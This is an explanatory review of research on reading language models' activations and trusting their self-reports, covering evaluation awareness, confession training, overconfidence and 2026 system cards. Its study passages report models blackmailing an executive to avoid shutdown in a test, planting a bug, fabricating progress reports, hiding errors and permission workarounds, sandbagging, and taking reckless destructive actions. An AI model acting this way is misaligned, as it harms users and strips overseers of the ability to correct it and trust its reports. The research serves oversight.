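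The training applied only to the text of the reflections. In the tests, the model was not asked for a reflection and did not write one. In the first test, Haiku had to summarise an agent's progress from 27 transcripts in which the agent had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one itself. In the second, 100 role-play prompts secretly instructed the model to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk. Another model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

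The researchers tested whether the new J-space contents had caused the improvement by removing the directions that had become more active, such as those for "ethical" and "truth".

| Test | Original model | After training | Original model, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Secret instructions to mislead | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

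In the first test, removing the words reduced the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so the words account for most of the improvement. In the second test, removing them reduced the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25, because the original model also became more deceptive without them. Most of the second improvement must have come from something else, such as words missing from the researchers' list.

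The result complicates attempts to train models to describe themselves. Such training is usually meant to improve a model's descriptions without changing its behaviour, but here practice at describing good conduct also changed how the model behaved. Finetuning models to predict their own tendency to agree had a similar side effect.

### Signs of being tested

The lens also picks up assessments that a model leaves out of its answer. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", the last probably referring to prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through the text it reads. The model then ignored the results and reported progress it had made up, without telling the user about its assessment.

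Gurnee and colleagues then asked whether recognising a test affects behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71 per cent of 180 runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail.

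The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments related to testing and fiction. The model then called the situation a test in only 3 per cent of the 180 runs and attempted blackmail in 13. It still refused in most runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. Recognising the test was therefore only part of the reason for its good behaviour. Removing the directions for 28 equally active but unrelated words would help show how much of the change came from general damage to the model's reasoning.

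To measure unspoken recognition across many conversations, they used a simple score:

score = average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log probability of 100 unrelated words

The probabilities come from the lens and are averaged over its readable layers. When the researchers rewrote the prompts in 11 sets of tests to look more like real use, the average score fell on every set, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. However, only 10 of 16 kinds of evaluation scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. A high score in a single conversation is also ambiguous, since the user may be discussing a novel.

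### How well the comparison with a workspace holds

The lens can name only concepts that fit into one token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for about 12,700 common words, using activations recorded just before each word. With it, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the extension sometimes shows the final answer and misses the steps before it. Neither version shows how concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are listed, for example, the reader cannot tell whether there are eight spiders or eight legs.

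In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens readouts are mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing the model could report, or they may encode reportable states in a way the lens cannot read. A state that the lens does not detect could therefore still be reportable.

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels with the human workspace in limited capacity, wide influence on other processing and use of the same information for many tasks. They also see early signs that the model monitors itself. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think of something, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent before the model was trained as an assistant. But nobody has shown that failing to suppress the thought causes the word to appear, so it may be a response to the instruction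 itself.

One of Dehaene and Naccache's doubts concerned ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by blending the input for two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot, since people can usually hold three or four. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 were related words for the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any one layer.

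The brain keeps information active through loops, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers only once. Claude also has no body, and it does not form lasting memories from its conversations.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, wrote the second of three commentaries that Anthropic published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They accept that some representations are unusually accessible but are less sure that these form a single workspace. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might be accessible through separate mechanisms and have little to do with each other. The lens would still group them, because it selects whatever tends to influence later words. That selection might also explain part of their wide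 influence inside the network.

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are probably not peculiar to Claude. But on some of the prompts he examined, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer worked about equally well, so the argument about which comes first may not apply to every model. He believes models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens shows it imperfectly. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce false positives, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

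### Translating activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in full sentences. One model writes the description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two models learn together. An accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the original activation.

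An accurate reconstruction does not show that the description is true. For example, the first model could write "a letter from Lisbon" whenever a text is formal, and the second could learn to turn that phrase into the activations for formal text. The reconstruction would be accurate, but a reader would wrongly think the text involved a letter. Gurnee and colleagues warn of this risk, and they also built a version in which the second model learns its task first and then stays fixed, so it cannot adapt to the first model's false descriptions. They expect this version to produce fewer false descriptions, but it recovers much less of the activation.

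Researchers therefore need checks other than reconstruction. The original work on autoencoders checked whether descriptions that mention a test track the model's recognition of one. It changed the activations to make the model treat a conversation more or less like a test, rewrote test prompts to look realistic, and compared tests with real use. If the descriptions track recognition, they should mention tests more often when recognition is stronger and less often when it is weaker.

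The lens can provide another check on the autoencoder. It does not use a model trained to write descriptions, so it is unlikely to repeat claims that the autoencoder invented. In audit transcripts from Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's description included recognition of a test at 198 of about 94,000 positions where the model's output did not. Gurnee and colleagues compared these positions with 594 others, using their lens score based on "fictional" and "simulation". One of the 198 scored higher than one of the 594 about 85 per cent of the time.

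An AI investigator, given either the lens or the autoencoder, also assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. With the lens, it did about as well as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on two. But the answer key came from the earlier work with autoencoders, so if the autoencoder had produced a false claim, the investigator would have been marked correct for repeating it.

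In one of the two transcripts where the lens did worse, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The lens showed nothing related to Russian at those positions. The lens may have missed the information, since the investigator saw readouts from only one layer, or the autoencoder's description may be false. Removing a direction for "Russian" from the early activations and checking whether the model still replied in Russian would help determine which explanation is right.

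## What evaluations and oversight can take from self-reports

Reading a model's activations takes access to its weights and tools that few evaluators have. Most have to ask the model instead, and several common practices depend on its answers. They need the model to get different things right:

| Practice | What the model has to report | What studies have found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether it can do a task | A skill | Models overestimate themselves but usually rank tasks better than chance |
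| Asking how sure it is of finished work | Whether one result is correct | Confidence is often high whether or not the work is right |
| Personality and value questionnaires | Habits across many situations | Answers predict behaviour poorly |
| Interviews about goals or welfare | Aims and current internal states | Models miss states that experimenters create, and can make up goals |
| Requests to admit misconduct | A past action or a hidden habit | Training can increase true admissions, but false ones also occur |
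| Reading its reasoning | The steps and influences behind an answer | Useful for steps the model has to write out, unreliable for influences such as hints |

### Predicting success at a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing these tasks from the ones they couldn't solve, although the Claude models showed some improvement.

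In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid work. A contract paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one, so a model with probability *p* of success could expect:

profit = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

It should therefore accept whenever *p* is above 50 per cent. The researchers chose tasks so that each model had an even chance of being able to solve the one it was offered. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer. Each model received nine offers in a row and could see the results of its earlier attempts. All the models stayed overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still earned much more on the ninth offer than on the first, mainly because they declined more contracts. They had become only slightly better at telling which ones they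 could complete.

Barkan and colleagues also expected estimates to improve as a model worked through a longer programming task, so they asked ten models for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder programming tasks and had other copies of each model estimate its chance of success. Some copies estimated before the work began and others after reading the finished code. The researchers told a third group to look for bugs in the code before estimating.

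| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after reading the code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Discrimination is the probability that a solved task got a higher estimate than an unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Copies that read the finished code did slightly worse than copies that had seen only the problem. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but they went the same way for all three models. Perhaps seeing plausible code made the copies more confident. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, a copy estimated a 45 per cent chance of success, because success depended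 on knowing the exact name of a setting. A copy that read the resulting code estimated 82 per cent, but the code failed.

Looking for bugs brought the models' estimates closer to the true success rates. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad code, so an evaluator could have done as well by scaling down the original estimates. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad code, though this could be due to chance.

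These copies had no memory of writing the code and judged it as a reviewer would, so the study is evidence about how well models assess work like their own and has little bearing on introspection. Someone who only wants to know whether the code works could use estimates made without introspection, but they would have to be more accurate than these.

Overconfidence can help oversight by exposing a model that underperforms on purpose. Suppose a model tries to hide its ability by scoring 50 out of 100 on a test. It estimates that it can answer 80 of the questions, but it can answer only 60 of those 80. If it tries to answer 50 of the 80 correctly and deliberately gets every other question wrong, it will score about 37.5 on average. Barkan and colleagues expect such a model to fall far enough below its target for evaluators to notice.

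### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

Personality questionnaires cover habits in very general terms. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two standard questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, and one on self-regulation. They then measured behaviour that psychologists have linked to these traits in people. In one task, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and decided how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

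About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction expected in people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Only the largest Qwen model matched the human directions significantly more often than chance. Telling models to be agreeable made them rate themselves as much more agreeable, but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

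However, the human pattern is a debatable standard. Agreeable people may tend to go along with others, but a model with a friendly tone could truthfully call itself agreeable and still keep its answer to a dilemma. By Shanks and St. John's information criterion, the questionnaire may have measured the wrong thing. Much of the analysis also covered one model at a time, so the trait scores could vary only with the prompt, the temperature and chance, which may have left little real variation to link to behaviour.

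*Strangers to Themselves*, by Blandfort and Pawar, avoids both problems by asking models to predict the same behaviour the researchers measured. For example, the researchers recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected, and asked the model to predict these rates. They did this for 12 models and nine sets of tests. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

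| Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, but about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from that same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

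Models' answers were no more accurate when they were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. When the models saw the exact questions, their answers matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were drawing on a general picture of how AI assistants behave.

This could be because models behave so similarly that there is nothing individual to report. To check, the researchers estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own:

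individual share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.75, the individual share is 36 per cent. For exam scores it was only about 4 per cent, because the same subjects are hard for different models. For tests of whether agents follow a policy it was as high as 97 per cent, yet self-reports based on descriptions of the situation still correlated with behaviour at 0.08 or less. These tests involve long interactions that anyone would find hard to forecast, so they do not measure self-knowledge alone.

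The models' predictions about themselves were also biased in their favour. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An evaluator who can't measure the behaviour may therefore do better to ask a model about AI agents in general, since those predictions are about as accurate and less biased.

These results look much worse than those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models reported their random preferences with a correlation of about 0.5. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that finetuning can connect a report to something the network represents in a single forward pass, but that no single pass represents a rate across many situations. This could explain part of the difference. A model could learn as a single fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings, but ordinary training doesn't give it a count of how often it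 has given in to users.

### Interviews and confessions

Welfare interviews depend on a model's reports of its current internal states. An interviewer who relied on Qwen2.5-32B's answers in Ferrara's study would have missed the pain vector, even though it strongly affected the model's choices.

Interviews about goals can fail in the opposite way, because a model may describe a goal it doesn't have. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher and had no implanted habit was asked directly, and it gave a specific "confession" that sounded misaligned. Its stated goals shared a theme of maximising engagement and data, but the details depended largely on the question. Among 14 models in the same study that did have implanted habits, tested with three prompts, the rate of confession varied greatly with the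 habit and the prompt.

OpenAI has trained models to admit misconduct. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well it did the task. A model that cheated should therefore lose nothing by admitting it. The trained models rarely failed to report their own misbehaviour.

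For an evaluator, the rate of false confessions matters as much as the rate of missed cases, because a model that confessed after every answer would miss nothing and still be useless to an evaluator. False confessions can also be detailed, as the control model's invented goals show.

Training models to be honest about small matters may also make them more honest about larger ones. *Split Personality Training* cites work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also admitted hidden aims in adversarial tests.

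*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore can't change the behaviour it is supposed to report, as it could if the same weights did both jobs. But as with introspection adapters, it is unclear whether the model is describing itself or the adapter has learned to read the model.

### What a denial is worth

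How much a denial should reassure an evaluator depends on how often a model that has the skill would deny it. In an invented example, evaluators think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can find a certain kind of security flaw. They ask it, and it says no. They know that models without the skill deny having it 95 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(skill | denial) = P(skill) × P(denial | skill) / P(denial)

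If models with the skill deny it 40 per cent of the time, the calculation is:

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 15%

The denial halves the probability that the model has the skill. If models with the skill deny it 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.27 / 0.935, or about 29 per cent, and the evaluators learn almost nothing. Asking again doesn't help much if the model gives the same answer for the same reason each time.

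An admission is more informative. A "yes" raises the probability from 30 to about 84 per cent in the first case and to about 46 per cent in the second.

For hidden habits, the second case may be closer to the truth, since the models that Shenoy and colleagues tested rarely described theirs without an adapter, though failing to mention a habit is not quite the same as denying it. For ordinary coding tasks, the main error is overconfidence. If, for example, models without the skill claim it half the time and models with it claim it 90 per cent of the time, a denial lowers the probability that a model has the skill from 30 to about 8 per cent, while a claim raises it only to about 44 per cent. So "I can't do that" can be strong evidence from a model that tends to overrate itself, but it would be much weaker if the model had learned to deny dangerous skills in particular.

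### Mistakes and concealment

A false report is deceit only if the model has the correct information and withholds it. The overconfident models in the contract experiment probably did not have it. They accepted and declined contracts much as someone who believed the models' stated probabilities would, and earned less as a result. Comparing a model's reports with its choices when something is at stake is a useful test of sincerity, and it does not require access to the model's internals.

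Blandfort and Pawar also ran a list experiment. In this survey method, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones, so they can admit to something without anyone knowing. If the models had been hiding what they knew about their behaviour, their counts might have revealed it. But the counts were uninformative wherever the direct reports had failed. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, though the researchers say they cannot fully rule out strategic misreporting.

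Models do sometimes conceal things, however. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, some of which had hidden errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If such a model later denied doing anything wrong, it would be harder to attribute the denial to ignorance.

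A sincere denial also does not prove that there is nothing to find. Ryd's gpt-oss-20b repeatedly reported not knowing the rules of a game it had learned to play, with no sign that it was lying. Training a model to be more honest may reduce concealment, but it does not by itself enable the model to describe everything it has learned. An auditor with good evidence that a model is honest could therefore trust its denials too much.

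### Reasons to keep asking

Self-reports are cheap. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, having a copy of the model review finished code cost about 23 cents per task, or 52 cents if it also searched for bugs. An auditor with thousands of possible problems to test for can use a model's answers to decide which to test first. If the answers indicate that the model flatters users, the auditor can test for flattery without trusting them, and a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it.

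Asking for a comparison instead of a rate can also make self-reports more accurate. When Blandfort and Pawar described two situations and asked in which one the behaviour would be more common, the correlation between answers and measured behaviour was 0.22, compared with 0.04 when they asked for a rate. This may be partly because a comparison doesn't require the model to give an incriminating number about itself.

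Training can improve reports too. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their preferences more accurately. In an audit of models with hidden habits, an investigator with an introspection adapter did somewhat better than one with the next best tool. But Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own behaviour improved only narrow predictions.

A reasonable policy is for auditors to add a test for any problem a model mentions, and to keep the tests for problems it denies having.

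### Controls for a sound test

The studies in this field suggest five controls for anyone who wants to know whether a model's reports can be trusted.

1. Measure the behaviour before asking about it, and measure it again after any training that teaches the model to report, since such training can change the behaviour.
2. Record how often the model gives the same answer before it has acquired the skill or habit, as Ryd did with addition. A copy that has had similar but harmless training is an even better comparison.
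3. Give an outside observer the same information. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behaviour from their records better than those models did themselves, so the useful information was in the records.
4. Include sham changes, in which the experimenter asks what has changed when nothing has. Like Ferrara, add random changes too, since a model might notice general damage without knowing what caused it.
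5. Try the method on models with known hidden habits or known abilities to report. Ferrara's finetuned model passed the test that the ordinary models had failed, so their failure was not due to a test that could not detect success.

For the sham changes, Ferrara uses a measure from the psychology of perception:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from 50 per cent, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve. A model that answers "yes" in 84 per cent of altered runs and 50 per cent of sham runs has a *d*′ of about 1. A model that answers "yes" equally often in both has a *d*′ of 0, even if it appears to detect many alterations.

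Suppose a model with a hidden habit reports it in 60 of 100 interviews. A copy given harmless training instead reports the same habit in 45, and an observer who has read samples of the first model's work names it in 55 of 100 attempts. Only 15 points of the first model's 60 per cent score reflect the habit, and only 5 go beyond what the observer could tell. With samples this small, the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

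Researchers have to implant known habits, usually through narrow finetuning, and these may be easier or harder for a model to report than habits that arise in ordinary training. An error rate measured on such models is the best available estimate for the probability calculation, but it may not apply to a new model whose problems nobody implanted.

### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

In 2026, Anthropic's assessments of new models relied increasingly on evidence from inside the network as well as on what the models said and did. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers looked for problems using natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that this revealed cases where the model believed it was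 being tested but did not say so. They confirmed their findings with independent methods.

Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview's activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning. The system card also examines one case in which the model hid a way around permissions and another in which it hid its access to the correct answer. In another experiment, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Suppressing these representations is more informative than detecting them, because it can show whether they affect the model's behaviour.

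By November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 included scores for what the model represented internally during audits. cheema (2026) explains the procedure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or higher means the internal evidence connects this recognition to a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

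cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap. If Mythos 5.2 behaves much better when it recognises a test, the audits make it look safer than it is. If it behaves the same either way, the 43 per cent hardly matters. The score by itself cannot tell a reader which is true.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations of this argument, including that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

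Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warned in December that more of a model's thinking may not appear in its text. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

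Anthropic already monitors its models in production with tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. The tools' reports can also be wrong, so they need the same controls as a model's own account. An auditor could run such a tool on a model with a known hidden habit and on a copy without it, and count how often the tool describes the habit in each.
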